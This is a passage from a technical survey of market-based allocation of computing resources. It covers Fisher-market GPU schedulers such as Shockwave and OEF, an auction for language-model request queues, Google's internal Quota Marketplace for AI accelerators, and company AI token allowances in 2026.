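In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have equal budgets and share two ten-core servers. Extra cores can speed up 53 per cent of Alice's job on the first server and 93 per cent of her job on the second. For Bob's jobs, the shares are 96 and 68 per cent. In equilibrium Alice gets 1.3 cores on the first server and 8.7 on the second, and Bob gets the rest. Each does about 20 per cent more work than they would with five cores on each server.

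Zahedi and colleagues measured 22 programs on 24-core servers and generated 50 populations of 40 to 1,000 users to run them. The market did better than the usual rule, which splits each server's cores in proportion to the entitlements of the users on it. It reached more than 90 per cent of the highest possible total progress, weighted by budget. The market gave every budget class at least its entitlement, whereas the allocation with the highest total favoured users with large budgets.

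The study also tried agents that allow for the effect of their own bids on prices. An agent that is alone on a server then bids very little there and spends its credits where it has rivals. Overall performance was about the same as with price-takers, and the gap shrank as more jobs shared each server. This suggests that influence over prices does limited harm in a large market where every good has several buyers, but the result does not cover a cluster where one team is large enough to fill a whole pool of chips. Cores are also easy to sell because a job can use any number from one upwards. The researchers could therefore round each share to a whole core, which would not work for a training job that needs 64 chips.

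### Jobs that speed up as they train

*Shockwave* applies the Fisher market to GPU training. The buyers are jobs, and in theory each has the same budget. Its measure of fairness, finish-time fairness, is the rule that Mahajan and colleagues proposed in Themis, written as a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{finishing time in the shared cluster}}{N \times \text{running time alone}},$$

where $N$ is the number of jobs competing for the cluster. If a job needs 5 hours alone and three jobs compete, its fair deadline is 15 hours. Finishing in 12 hours gives a $\rho$ of 0.8, and finishing in 18 gives 1.2. A value above 1 counts as unfair. The measure is still in use. *OAK* (2026) compares its scheduler with a version of Gavel, another 2020 scheduler, that makes the largest $\rho$ as small as possible. The Fisher equilibrium minimises the product of all the jobs' $\rho$ values instead.

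The deadline depends on how long a job would take alone, but a job's speed can change as it runs. Many training jobs start with small batches of data and move to larger ones, which shortens each pass through the data. Suppose a job makes 100 passes, at two minutes each for the first 50 and one minute each after that. Alone, it takes 150 minutes. A scheduler that assumes the current speed will continue initially estimates 200 minutes, so with three jobs competing it sets the deadline at 600 minutes instead of 450. It then gives the job too little time on the chips early on. When the job speeds up, the scheduler corrects the deadline, but the job may already be too far behind to meet it.

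In one case from *Shockwave*'s workload, a job doubled its batch size three times and became up to 1.7 times as fast. Under Themis, which updates its estimates after each change, the job finished at 2.07 times its fair deadline, compared with 3.07 times when the scheduler ignored the changes.

A market that assumes constant speeds has the same fault. If a job becomes twice as fast after 10 of 20 rounds, a GPU for all 20 is worth 30 units of progress to it, but the market values it at only 20 and so computes its equilibrium from the wrong preferences. Wrong speed estimates also reduce efficiency. In another example, a scheduler that tries to finish everything early runs two jobs ahead of a third because they look longer. They then speed up and turn out to be shorter than the third job, which the scheduler has left too late. The whole set takes 22.3 per cent longer than it would if the scheduler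 had foreseen the speedups, and 30 per cent longer if the scheduler never updates its estimates.

In theory, a scheduler can fix this by treating a GPU in each round as a separate good and letting each job value each round differently. With linear utilities this is an ordinary Fisher market, so the earlier theorems apply, including the sharing incentive, which here means that no job's $\rho$ exceeds 1. But computing the equilibrium requires knowing each job's values for future rounds.

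### Forecasts and a planning window

*Shockwave* forecasts changes in a job's batch size under two common rules. One rule switches between a small and a large size, and the other only ever doubles the size. Each rule fixes the order of the sizes, so the scheduler only has to forecast how long each stage will last. It first assumes that all stages are equal, so a job with 100 passes and four possible stages gets a forecast of 25 passes for each. If the first stage turns out to last 40 passes, the scheduler divides the remaining 60 equally among the other three. Over 200 jobs, the average error in stage length was 6 per cent, and forecasts of total running time were 84 per cent accurate.

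The scheduler plans only 30 to 60 minutes ahead, in two-minute rounds, and makes a new plan when the window ends or when jobs arrive, finish or change speed. It never posts prices. In each round, a job either runs on all the GPUs it asked for or doesn't run, and the scheduler chooses the plan that maximises, apart from scaling constants,

$$\sum_j \hat\rho_j^{\,5} \log u_j \;-\; \lambda H.$$

Here $u_j$ is the share of job $j$'s training that will have been completed, $\hat\rho_j$ is the job's predicted finish-time fairness, and $H$ is the estimated time needed to finish all the jobs. The first term is the Eisenberg–Gale objective with $\hat\rho_j^{\,5}$ in place of the budget.

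The budgets in the working system are therefore far from equal. A job on course to finish 20 per cent late has a weight of about 2.5, and one on course to finish 20 per cent early has a weight of about 0.33, so the late job has more than seven times the budget. The theorems about equal budgets don't cover this system. The penalty on $H$ also pushes the plan towards finishing every job early, which the market alone would not do.

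Finding the best plan is a hard integer problem, so the researchers limit the solver to 15 seconds, an eighth of a round, and run it in the background during the previous round. In simulations of a 256-GPU cluster, the objective value it reached in that time was within 0.03 per cent of the best possible for 500 jobs and within 0.44 per cent for 2,000.

### How much *Shockwave* gained

The main test ran 120 jobs on 32 identical GPUs. Each job trained a small image, language or recommendation model on one to eight GPUs for 12 minutes to 5 hours. The mix of jobs came from a synthetic workload generator. The table compares the results with those of Themis, Gavel and AlloX, a scheduler that aims for a short average completion time.

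| Test | Cluster and jobs | Improvement in time to finish all jobs | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cluster | 32 GPUs, 120 jobs | 1.3 times | Worst ρ 1.82, about half the others' |
| Simulation | 64 to 256 GPUs, 220 to 900 jobs | 1.26 to 1.37 times | Worst ρ 1.32 on average, 4 per cent of jobs late |
| Simulation, no job changes speed | – | 18 per cent | Under 5 per cent of jobs late, up to 18 per cent for the others |
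| Simulation, job lengths and arrivals from a production cluster | 32 GPUs | 20 per cent | Similar advantage |
| Real cluster, half the usual competition | 14 GPUs | 8 per cent | Worst ρ near 1 for all schedulers |

The simulator's results differed from the real cluster's by only about 5 per cent, so the larger simulations are probably a fair guide to how the same kind of jobs would run on more GPUs.

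Fair scheduling was only slightly slower on this workload. A scheduler designed only to finish all the jobs early took about as long as *Shockwave* on the real cluster, but 70.8 per cent of its jobs missed their fair deadlines and its worst $\rho$ was 5.79. That scheduler was 5 to 9 per cent faster than *Shockwave* in the larger simulations.

The guarantee that no job has a $\rho$ above 1 didn't hold on a real cluster, where the worst job reached 1.82. The proof assumes divisible GPUs, a known future and a fixed set of jobs, but on the test cluster jobs needed whole GPUs, forecasts were imperfect, and new jobs kept arriving.

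More than half of the speed gain does not come from forecasting, since the gain was 18 per cent when no job changed speed and about 30 per cent when all did. Some of that 18 per cent may come from the reweighting and the penalty on late finishing, which were both left on in the test without speed changes. Themis is also a market of sorts. According to *JASDA* (2025), its jobs bid for GPUs in a kind of auction, and it uses the partial-allocation rule that discourages lying. The comparison is therefore partly between two market designs. The researchers also tuned their own scheduler's settings but ran Themis at its defaults. That could matter, because Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, a study of shared research computing in Britain, found in simulations that simple rules came close to the best possible schedule once tuned.

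The scheduler also needs reasonably accurate forecasts of running times. When the researchers added random errors of up to 100 per cent to these forecasts, the scheduler lost over 30 per cent of its efficiency and did no better than competing schedulers. Fairness worsened only slowly as the errors grew.

The experiments compare the *Shockwave* prototype with Pollux, a 2021 scheduler that changes the number of GPUs a job uses as conditions change. The average job finished three times as fast under Pollux, but the time to finish all jobs was similar and *Shockwave* was much fairer. Pollux also changes batch sizes automatically, which lowered one image model's accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. *Shockwave* keeps every job at the number of GPUs it requested, so no buyer in the tests responds to a high price by buying fewer.

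### Sharing unlike chips, and lying about them

*Shockwave*'s GPUs were all of one type, so its jobs could not trade old chips for new ones. *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Mo, Xu and Lau, 2024) tested OEF, a scheduler for clusters with several types of GPU. OEF has no prices and is not a market. Its "cooperative" mode maximises total training speed, measured in multiples of the slowest GPU's speed, provided no user would prefer another's chips.

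An equal-budget equilibrium is envy-free and so meets the same condition. OEF's total is therefore always at least as high as the market's for the same reported speeds. The two totals are sometimes equal. Suppose three users share one slow GPU and one fast one, and the fast one is 2, 3 and 4 times as fast for them. OEF gives the slow GPU to the first user and half of the fast one to each of the others, for a total speed of 4.5. A Fisher market in which each user has 1 credit produces the same allocation, with prices of 1 credit for the slow GPU and 2 for the fast one. The total is 4.33 under Gavel and 4.35 under the trading scheme by Chaudhary and colleagues.

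Mo and colleagues prove that no scheduler can achieve the highest total speed and strategy-proofness along with either envy-freeness or the sharing incentive. To maximize total speed, the scheduler gives the user who gains least from fast chips just enough of them to prevent envy. If that user claims to gain more from fast chips, the scheduler has to give it more of them to prevent envy.

In the paper's example, two users share one slow and one fast GPU. The fast GPU is 2 times as fast as the slow one for the first user and 5 times as fast for the second. The first user gets the whole slow GPU and a quarter of the fast one, for a speed of 1.5. If it falsely reports a speed-up of 4, it gets three eighths of the fast GPU and its speed rises 16.7 per cent to 1.75, while total speed falls from 5.25 to 4.875. The market gives these same allocations for both the true and the false report. The theorem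 applies only to rules that reach the highest total speed, so it doesn't cover every Fisher equilibrium, but the earlier results on misreporting show that the market isn't strategy-proof either.

OEF's second mode aims to prevent lying by giving every user the same speed, calculated from the speed-ups each user reports. A user who exaggerates appears faster than it is and gets fewer chips. But the paper's definition of strategy-proofness covers only exaggeration, and users can gain by understating. In the same example, honest reports give both users a speed of 2.14, which is less than the 3 that the second user would get from half of each GPU. If the second user claims that the fast GPU is barely more than twice as fast for it, the scheduler gives it three quarters of that GPU, and its true speed is about 3.75. OEF measures speed-ups in short trial runs that the users choose, so a user could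 understate by picking a job that gains little from new chips.

On a real cluster with 24 GPUs of three kinds and 20 users, the cooperative mode raised total training speed by up to 32 per cent over Gavel and the trading scheme. The allocation rule accounted for 20 per cent, and the rest came from better placement of jobs on machines, which any scheduler could copy. The second mode gained up to 10 per cent, also from placement. In a three-day test with 50 users, jobs finished 17 to 19 per cent sooner. When the researchers programmed one of four users to exaggerate under the second mode, that user lost speed, and so did the cluster, by about 10 per cent. They reported no test with a user who understated.

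### Bidding for a place in the queue

The auction by Harris and colleagues, in which users pay cash for earlier service from a language model, is the quasi-linear counterpart to these budget-only schedulers. To keep the prefix cache intact, the server groups requests that start with the same text and finishes one group before starting the next, so it doesn't discard stored text it is about to need. The group with the highest average bid goes first, and bids set the order within each group in the same way.

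Suppose four requests about one document bid \$10, \$1, \$1 and \$0 to go first rather than last, and a fifth, unrelated request bids \$4. Each request's value falls evenly with its place in the queue. The group is ranked by its average bid of \$3, so the fifth request goes first, and the total value is \$12.25. Strict bid order would raise the total to \$13.75, but it would split the group by putting the fifth request second. Under the VCG rule, the fifth request pays \$3 because it moves each of the other four back one place, a quarter of the way from first to last, and their bids to go first rather than last total \$12.

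Keeping groups together never loses more than half of the possible value. If an order keeps groups together, so does its reverse, and a request near the front of one is equally near the back of the other. The values of the two orders therefore add up to the sum of all the bids. No order can be worth more than that sum, so the better of the two achieves at least half of the best possible value.

The tests queued 1,024 requests for a 32-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The requests came from reading questions, mathematics problems and the records of coding agents. When values were drawn independently at random, the auction's order produced 12 to 18.6 per cent more value than an order that protected the cache and ignored the bids. When only one group of related requests bid anything, the gain was up to 100 per cent. The time to the first token hardly changed. The auction achieved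 about 80 per cent of the value of strict bid order.

Strict bid order made requests wait longer, because the server had to keep rereading text. Requests from coding agents waited on average 2.4 times as long for their first token as they did in the auction. With long shared documents, the average wait was about 12 times as long, at 559 seconds compared with 46. The measure of value counts a request's place in the queue and not the seconds it waits, so it makes strict bid order look better than it is, and the auction's 80 per cent probably understates how well it does. In one workload all the shared text fitted in the cache, and the average wait was 28 seconds in every order. Keeping groups together there lost 20 per cent of the value without shortening the average wait.

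Large batches help the auction because they contain more related requests to group. Its advantage over the order that ignored bids was only 1 per cent with 32 requests per batch, but 12 per cent with all 1,024. Larger batches also take longer to collect. When requests arrived at one per second and the server could keep up, raising the batch from 64 requests to 512 added about 280 seconds to the average wait, so an auction of this kind is useful only when requests are already queuing.

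The program that keeps a user within budget bids a fraction $1/(1+\mu)$ of each request's value, where $\mu$ rises after an auction in which the user pays more than the average budget per auction and falls after one in which the user pays less. This fraction plays the same role as the bidding factor in the market with retained money. If conditions stay stable, the program's total shortfall relative to the best bids in hindsight grows with the square root of the number of auctions, so the average loss per auction shrinks towards zero. In a simulation of 60 auctions, half of the users had budgets equal to half of what honest bidding would have cost them. Their programs spent more than the target at first, while $\mu$ was still small, and less than the target later.

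### What a replayed workload can't show

Tests like these usually replay recorded jobs or generate new ones from statistics about old ones. Zachariadis and colleagues argue that nobody could ethically try out alternative schedules on a live national system. They asked British facilities for job records for simulations, but none could provide any on workable terms because of privacy rules and the work involved, so they used public American records. Replaying those was realistic, but the jobs competed little for machines, and they had to create heavier workloads to see any effect of the allocation rules.

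A replay also keeps demand fixed. The jobs in a record are the ones people submitted under the old rules, often when another request cost them nothing. With a price on each hour, some users would wait for a quieter time, ask for fewer chips or drop the run. Lower demand could change the results considerably. *Shockwave*'s advantage in finishing time was 35 per cent with three jobs competing for each GPU and 19 per cent with two. If prices led users to withdraw a third of their requests, that advantage could shrink by nearly half, though the replay also doesn't count the benefit of the withdrawals themselves.

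The values in the tests are assumptions too. *Shockwave* measures each job's progress as a share of its own training, and OEF measures speed relative to the slowest chip. Neither measure accounts for urgency, and a student's practice run counts as much as a company's main product. Harris and colleagues include urgency, but they drew most of the values from a random distribution in which a few requests are worth far more than the rest, and they assumed that everyone bid honestly. The gain ranged from 12 to 100 per cent depending on who bid, so a provider couldn't predict its own gain without knowing its customers.

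Real users would also look for weaknesses in these schedulers. In the *Shockwave* tests, nobody split a job to collect extra budgets. The dishonest user in the OEF test made a single scripted false claim. A real user could try several and keep the one that worked, or agree with others on what to claim. Harris and colleagues leave such collusion to future work. Evidence on how people behave has to come from markets where they spend budgets they care about, such as the one at Google that Sivan and colleagues describe, which allocates several hundred thousand accelerators among real teams.

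## Observation: internal markets for computer time in operation

### Early markets

Ivan Sutherland's *A futures market in computer time* (1968) describes an auction in which the price of computer time moved with demand and more important projects got better access. The auction avoided the regular swings in use that came with monthly allowances. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008) report in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* that the auction was for time on a PDP-1 computer at Harvard, and they know of no earlier market in computer time.

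Interest in pricing faded quickly. In 2005 Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, put this down to schemes that were too complex for what they achieved. Most early shared machines also had one owner and fairly cooperative users. The researchers then listed the obstacles that later markets had met:

- **Policy.** A market makes its owners state whose work should come first, and researchers who shared machines had never agreed on that.
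- **Bundles.** Memory is useless without some processor time to go with it, so a seller can't easily price each resource alone.
- **Forecasts.** Buyers had to predict their needs minutes or days ahead. If they asked for too little, they won something they couldn't use, and if they asked for too much, they were more likely to lose.
- **Currency.** Nearly all the markets used credits with no outside value. Heavy users ran out, other users hoarded, and each newcomer's opening balance caused inflation.
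- **Valuation.** Few people know what four hours of processor time is worth to them a week before a conference deadline, and hardly anyone had studied how a bidding screen should ask.

Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money. They expected researchers to resent losing machines to richer groups, but pointed out that research grants already have a similar effect.

Several of the same researchers ran two markets in which users bid credits. Bellagio sold extra processor time on PlanetLab, a research network of more than 800 machines worldwide. Every user already had a free share, and Bellagio received only 23 bids before it closed in the summer of 2005. Mirage controlled 148 wireless sensors at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley, and bidding was the only way to use them. It received 322 bids in six months. Individual users' bids for an hour on one sensor varied by up to four orders of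 magnitude, which suggests that urgency varies a lot. Some of the low bids came from users who saw nobody else was bidding, so the range overstates the differences in value.

### Google's auctions of 2009

Google's first market sold long-term quotas of ordinary computing capacity. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes six trial auctions held over several months. Engineering teams received "budget dollars" and could buy from the company or trade with each other. Processors, memory and disk in each cluster were separate goods. Each team bid by listing bundles that would suit it equally well and the most it would pay for any one of them. A program raised the price of every good in short supply until demand no longer exceeded supply. With about 100 bidders and 100 goods, this took a few minutes.

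In the completed trades, most purchases were in underused clusters and most sales were in crowded ones. Several large teams sold their capacity in the most expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to keep growing there, because reconfiguring their software for another cluster would have taken engineering time. Google didn't need to know how much time, since each team could weigh it against the price difference. But Google had set high starting prices in crowded clusters, so the results don't show how much of the movement came from competition between bidders.

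Teams also learned how to bid. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.92 per cent to 0.09 per cent. Some teams profited from price differences between auctions, and Google responded with a budgeting process meant to discourage hoarding and inflated estimates. This kind of resale can't happen in a Fisher market, where users only buy.

### Credits, income and market weights

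Google's current market, the Quota Marketplace, allocates AI accelerators for training. According to Sivan and colleagues, several thousand people use it each day, and it manages a double-digit percentage of the company's AI chips.

Google sets budgets at two levels. Company administrators give each business unit a market weight, which is its total purchasing power. The unit's own administrators then give each team an income in the unit's local credits. If unit $k$ has weight $W_k$ and issues $C_k$ credits an hour, each credit is worth

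$$\frac{W_k}{C_k}$$

standard units, the common currency in which the market compares bids.

The claim that credits are not zero-sum needs qualifying, because raising one team's income can reduce what the others can spend. Suppose a unit has a weight of 600 and three teams with incomes of 100 credits an hour each. A credit is worth 2 standard units, so each team can spend 200 standard units an hour. If the administrator doubles one team's income, a credit is worth only 1.5 standard units. That team can now spend 300 an hour, while the other two can spend only 150 each, a quarter less than before.

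Sivan and colleagues answer the 2005 objection about policy by noting that everyone at a company shares the aim of creating value for it. Managers settle disputes about what is valuable, and credits pass down the same hierarchy. The market therefore relies on managers to judge importance when they set weights and incomes. PlanetLab, whose machines belonged to some 400 separate sites, had no comparable authority.

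### How a team bids

Users submit jobs as they did before the market existed, and each job joins its team's priority queue. A bidding program works down the queue, estimates what each job will cost, and adds up the estimates to set the team's bid for each type of chip. A user can set a maximum price for a job, and a team can cap its total bid at a multiple of its income. Everyone can see current prices, several months of price history, and their team's balance and rate of spending.

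The program removes much of the work of valuing jobs, since a team only has to rank them. The ranking gives the order in which jobs should run, and a maximum price shows whether a job is worth running at today's price. Most users keep the default settings except when prices are volatile. If the defaults spend credits at about the rate they arrive, bids contain less information about urgency than the theory assumes.

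Forecasting is also easier than in the older markets. The market clears about once a minute, so a team doesn't have to commit to a purchase days ahead. The team still has to judge whether to spend now or save.

### One round

Suppose 90 chips of one type are for sale. Business Unit 1 has a weight of 120 and issues 240 credits an hour, so each of its credits is worth half a standard unit. Business Unit 2 has a weight of 80 and issues 40 credits an hour, so each of its credits is worth 2 standard units. Each team bids its whole hourly income.

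A team that needs $d_i$ chips and bids $b_i$ gets $\min(d_i, b_i/p)$ chips, where $p$ is the lowest price per chip that keeps total demand within supply.

| Team | Unit | Chips needed | Bid in local credits | Bid in standard units | Chips received | Payment per hour in standard units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| K | 1 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| L | 2 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

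The price is 2 standard units per chip-hour, because 10 + 80/2 + 80/2 = 90. Team K's bid would buy 20 chips, but the team needs only 10, so it keeps half of its bid.

Suppose a surge in customer traffic takes away 30 chips. At the next clearing, the price rises to 3.2, and Teams J and L drop to 25 chips each. Team K keeps its 10 chips but pays 32 units instead of 20. Nobody has to renegotiate quotas or change balances.

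Some business units also own chips from before the market existed. Suppose a unit owns $s$ chips and buys $z$ more from the shared supply at the market price $p_*$. It charges its own teams

$$p_k = p_* \, \frac{z}{s+z},$$

which exactly covers what it pays the market. If Unit 2 owns 20 chips in the original round, Team L's 80 units still pay for 40 shared chips at a price of 2. Team L gets 60 chips in all, at an internal price of 1.33.

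Teams in different units can therefore pay different prices for the same chip. If a unit's discount is larger on old chips than on new ones, its teams also face a different relative price for the two, and trading with another unit's teams could benefit both sides. The proof that the market is Pareto efficient requires all teams to face the same prices, and Sivan and colleagues leave unit-owned chips out of the model they use for it.

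### The 120-minute rule

A team can make a bid only if it could keep paying at that rate for the next 120 minutes. If its balance is $B$ and its hourly income is $I$, the highest hourly bid it can sustain for two hours is

$$b = I + \frac{B}{2}.$$

A team with an income of 50 credits an hour and a balance of 300 can therefore bid up to 200 an hour. If it keeps bidding the maximum and pays its full bid, its balance halves about every 83 minutes.

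The rule keeps prices steadier. Google credits income and deducts charges only every five minutes, so without the rule a team with few savings might bid high just after its income arrived and drop out just before the next payment. The rule also stops a team from emptying its account in one burst. However, a team that wants many chips for a ten-minute demonstration needs enough credits for two hours, although it pays only for the ten minutes.

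### What Google prices

The 2009 auctions priced processors, memory and disk separately, so a team could redesign its software to use less of whichever was expensive. The Quota Marketplace prices only accelerators and allots other resources in proportion to them, which avoids the bundling problem and gives users a single price per type of chip. But users get no discount for jobs that need little memory, and may have to buy extra chips for jobs that need an unusual amount. This simplification does little harm as long as accelerators remain the bottleneck.

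Google also considered running a separate market for each location, as the theory would suggest, but chose one worldwide market for each type of chip. Supply at many sites was small and fragmented, so local prices would have been volatile, and smaller sites averaged about 3 per cent lower occupancy than larger ones. A worldwide market also reduces the influence of large teams over prices.

### How close it is to a Fisher market

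| Feature | Fisher market | Quota Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Fixed and spent once | Regular income, with unspent credits carried over |
| Leftover credits | Worthless | Can buy chips later, but teams can't cash them out |
| Cost of budgets | None to the user | Business units pay dollars for their purchasing power |
| Demand | Often unlimited | Capped at what the team's queued jobs need |
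| Choice between chip types | Each user picks its best bundle at the final prices | A program divides the team's bid among chip types before prices are known |
| Prices | The same for everyone | Lower for units that own chips |

A business unit could have spent the dollars on staff or equipment, so it behaves somewhat like a quasi-linear user when it decides how much purchasing power to pay for. Sivan and colleagues cite these payments in reply to the 2005 objection that virtual currencies have no real value. But the unit pays for the purchasing power it is assigned, not for the chips its teams use, so once it has paid, it has no financial reason to want its teams to spend fewer credits. The teams can use credits only for chips.

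Carrying balances over gives Team K a reason to release chips it doesn't need, because it can save the 20 units for a busier day. A team with no busier day ahead is again tempted to use up its credits.

The way teams divide their bids is further from the theory. In a Fisher market, users see the prices before choosing, but Google's bidding program has to estimate them. It can correct a poor estimate a minute later, much as users do in proportional response, but the convergence proofs for that method don't cover Google's program.

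### What happened to chip use

Sivan and colleagues compared two pools, each with hundreds of thousands of chips of the same popular type. One ran under the market and the other under conventional quotas. Average occupancy was 93 per cent in the market and 75 per cent under quotas. Opportunistic work, meaning jobs that run on spare chips without any priority from the company, took up 5.67 per cent of chips in the market and 33.5 per cent under quotas. Subtracting it leaves about 87 per cent of chips on prioritised work in the market and about 42 per cent under quotas.

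The difference in prioritised work is partly a matter of definition. Any job that wins chips with credits counts as prioritised, even if the price is very low because few others want them. Under quotas, the same job running on another team's idle chips would count as opportunistic. The 18-point gain in occupancy doesn't depend on this definition.

The people who built the market also chose the comparison, and nobody assigned teams to the two pools at random. The market suits exploratory work that can tolerate interruption, and such jobs can fill gaps in the schedule that other jobs can't. If the quota pool held more jobs that needed guaranteed chips, some of its idle capacity was a deliberate reserve. Comparing the same teams before and after they joined the market would help, but their jobs might change too. AuYoung and colleagues had this problem with Mirage, where they couldn't reconstruct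 the requests that users would have made under a different scheduler.

Occupancy also doesn't measure output. A chip counts as occupied even while its job is stalled, repeating lost work or barely using the chip's arithmetic units, as half of the jobs on the Princeton cluster did. The market interrupts jobs somewhat more often than static quotas do, which adds to the repeated work. If jobs in the two pools otherwise used their chips equally well, the extra interruptions would have to waste about a fifth of the market's occupied time to cancel the benefit of its higher occupancy.

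The market also gained chips that quotas had left mostly idle. Some were reserves for surges in customer traffic, and others had arrived before the date on which a business unit would start paying for them. Google can take chips back from the market within minutes, so it could lend them out in the meantime. Over ten weeks, these sources always added at least about 25 per cent to the market's capacity. Prices may not have been essential, since any scheduler that reallocated chips every minute could have used the reserves. The market determined who got them and spread the loss when Google took them back.

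### How users responded to prices

When Google added new accelerators to a market pool and a quota pool at the same time, occupancy closely followed the new supply in the market but lagged well behind it in the quota pool. Google made no general announcement about the new chips in the market, and users found them because they were cheap.

Prices also led users to change their software. A new type of chip was very cheap when it entered the market, because users had to adapt their jobs to run on it. Its price then rose exponentially until it nearly matched that of a comparable older type. Users told each other about the cheap chips by email and chat, and management didn't order anyone to switch.

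Alibaba's records don't show whether users who ask for a particular GPU model would switch if another were cheaper. At Google, enough users switched to move the price. However, similar prices for the two types don't show that the market gained much by moving teams between them. Those gains depend on how much teams differ in the benefit they get from one type over the other, and a price reflects only the teams that are close to indifferent.

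The market can also redirect large numbers of chips to one project. Sivan and colleagues report that some very large tasks that once would have taken several quarters now take weeks. The project receives more credits, which raises prices, so many other teams can each buy less compute. Each of those teams may lose less than a single team would by giving up its whole quota, but the report of faster projects doesn't include how much work the other teams lost.

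### Where the market and the machines disagree

The market treats chips of one type as interchangeable, but the scheduler has to put each job on particular machines. In about 10 per cent of cases, a team has enough quota but its job is tied to a location that is full. Google accepts this in order to have one large, stable market for each type of chip.

The layout of free chips causes problems in about 1 per cent of cases. A job may have quota for 64 chips when no connected block of 64 is free, and the scheduler then has to interrupt other jobs to make room. That rate seems low given that gang scheduling can leave a small market with no equilibrium, but a huge fleet with many jobs that can wait is much easier to fill. The figure counts cases rather than chip-hours, and large jobs are the hardest to place and use the most chips, so the share of time lost could be higher. Google hopes eventually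 to include the layout of chips in prices.

The delay between submitting a job and starting it wasted 1.3 per cent of occupancy across the fleet. Google cut the median time for a market cycle from 100 seconds to under 30. Part of the remaining delay occurred because the market and the scheduler were separate programs that could have different information about which chips were free. Google recently moved the choice of location into the market, which cut the total delay to about 30 seconds and recovered some of the lost occupancy.

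That change also makes more of the system depend on one program. In the original design, if the market failed, the scheduler would keep using the last quotas it had received. Chips would stay with the teams that had most recently won them, and more of the fleet would run opportunistic work until the market was running again.

### Ways to cheat

Google's rules forbid employees from deliberately disrupting other teams, so Sivan and colleagues discuss cheating mainly as a risk for markets without such rules. Experience with Mirage suggests rules are useful even among colleagues. Its users were researchers, and within four months at least one had found a way around the auction.

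Mirage accepted bids in order of price per sensor-hour, skipping any that no longer fitted. One user bid 1,590 credits for all 97 sensors of one type for 32 hours, or about 0.51 per sensor-hour. A second user bid 130 credits for 40 of those sensors for four hours, or 0.81 per sensor-hour. Mirage accepted the second bid first, so the first user's request for all 97 no longer fitted. The second user then took the other 57 sensors with bids of 5 credits and 1 credit, paying 136 credits in total. That was 0.35 per sensor-hour, less than the first user had offered. Training jobs that need many chips at once would be open to the same trick in an auction of this kind.

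Google's design lets business units issue their own credits, which creates a risk that a unit will raise the value of its teams' savings by issuing fewer new credits. Suppose a unit with a weight of 100 issues 1,000 credits an hour, so that each is worth 0.1 standard units, and its teams save one hour's income. If the unit then cuts its issue to 100 credits an hour, each credit is worth 1 unit, and the purchasing power of the 1,000 saved credits rises from 100 units to 1,000. The 120-minute rule and the cap on bids slow the spending of this windfall but do not remove it.

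Google could fix this by recording the exchange rate at which each credit was issued, but then two credits in the same account could be worth different amounts. It could also shrink old balances whenever a unit's currency rises in value. Teams would keep the same purchasing power but would see credits disappear because of a decision by the head of their unit. Sivan and colleagues expect this would cause many complaints and regard the problem as unsolved.

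A savings tax would reduce the windfall. Every four hours, Mirage took 5 per cent of any balance above an account's baseline and shared it among all accounts. At that rate, an excess balance would halve in a little over two days, so a team couldn't save for a deadline a month away. Saving is the main way a team can show that its work is more urgent at some times than at others.

The other risk is a bid from a job that can't run. Teams bid for the chips their queued jobs need but pay only for jobs that start. A hostile team could submit a job that needs every chip of one type at one location, and set it to fail immediately if it ever starts. Suppose such a team bids 80 standard units in the earlier round. The price rises from 2 to 3, and Teams J and L get about 27 chips each instead of 40 while still paying 80 units each. The hostile team's job can't start with its share of about 27 chips,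 so the team pays nothing.

Charging teams for all the chips they are allocated, used or not, would stop them from holding idle chips for free. But honest teams would also pay when a scheduler conflict kept their jobs from starting. These conflicts should become rarer as the market and the scheduler merge, which makes this remedy more practical than it was at first.

Sivan and colleagues also consider VCG pricing, which would charge each job for the loss it causes to others. A small job that displaced nobody would be almost free, and a huge job that never ran wouldn't raise the prices others pay. But VCG could charge two jobs different prices for identical chips, which is harder for users to understand than one price per chip. It also encourages honest bids only if users value the credits they keep, so a team with more credits than it can use would have little reason to bid honestly.

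## Case reports and surveys: company token budgets and research credits

Google's market allocates chips that the company owns. Most firms instead buy tokens from an outside vendor, and in 2026 many gave employees a monthly allowance for them. Employees can spend the allowance only on AI, much as a team can spend credits only inside its cluster, so these schemes offer some evidence of how people behave with restricted budgets. Researchers who use public supercomputers often have restricted budgets too.

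### The allowances

Uber's limit is the best documented, because a spokesperson confirmed it to Bloomberg for *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), published on 2 June. Atlassian, an Australian software firm, introduced "AI wallets" for its research and development staff in July, according to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* (2026). An Atlassian spokesperson told The Guardian that the wallets raised the amount staff could spend.

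Accenture and Salesforce dispute how reporters described leaked documents. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only \$29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) quoted an internal announcement about how the consulting firm would pay for Claude, Anthropic's model, from 1 October. Accenture then told Forbes that reports of a "firm limit" were incorrect and that the \$29 illustrated one part of its funding approach (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). At Salesforce, chief operating officer Miguel Milano set limits by role in a memo to three departments, which Business Insider reported and *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of \$100 to \$1,000* (Business of GTM, 2026) describes in detail. A spokesperson replied that Salesforce has no companywide individual budgets and leaves the matter to team leaders. The report and the reply may both be accurate, since the memo covered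 only part of the company.

| Firm | Reported in 2026 | Monthly allowance | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 2 June | \$1,500 per AI coding tool | Each tool has its own limit |
| Atlassian | 30 July | \$500 to \$2,000, by role | One wallet for four products; use stops at the limit, but staff can ask for more |
| Accenture | 15 October | \$29 of Claude use paid centrally | A project has to pay for the rest |
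| Salesforce | 29 November | \$1,000 for technical sales, \$500 for technical support and services, \$100 for non-technical sales | Managers can approve more |

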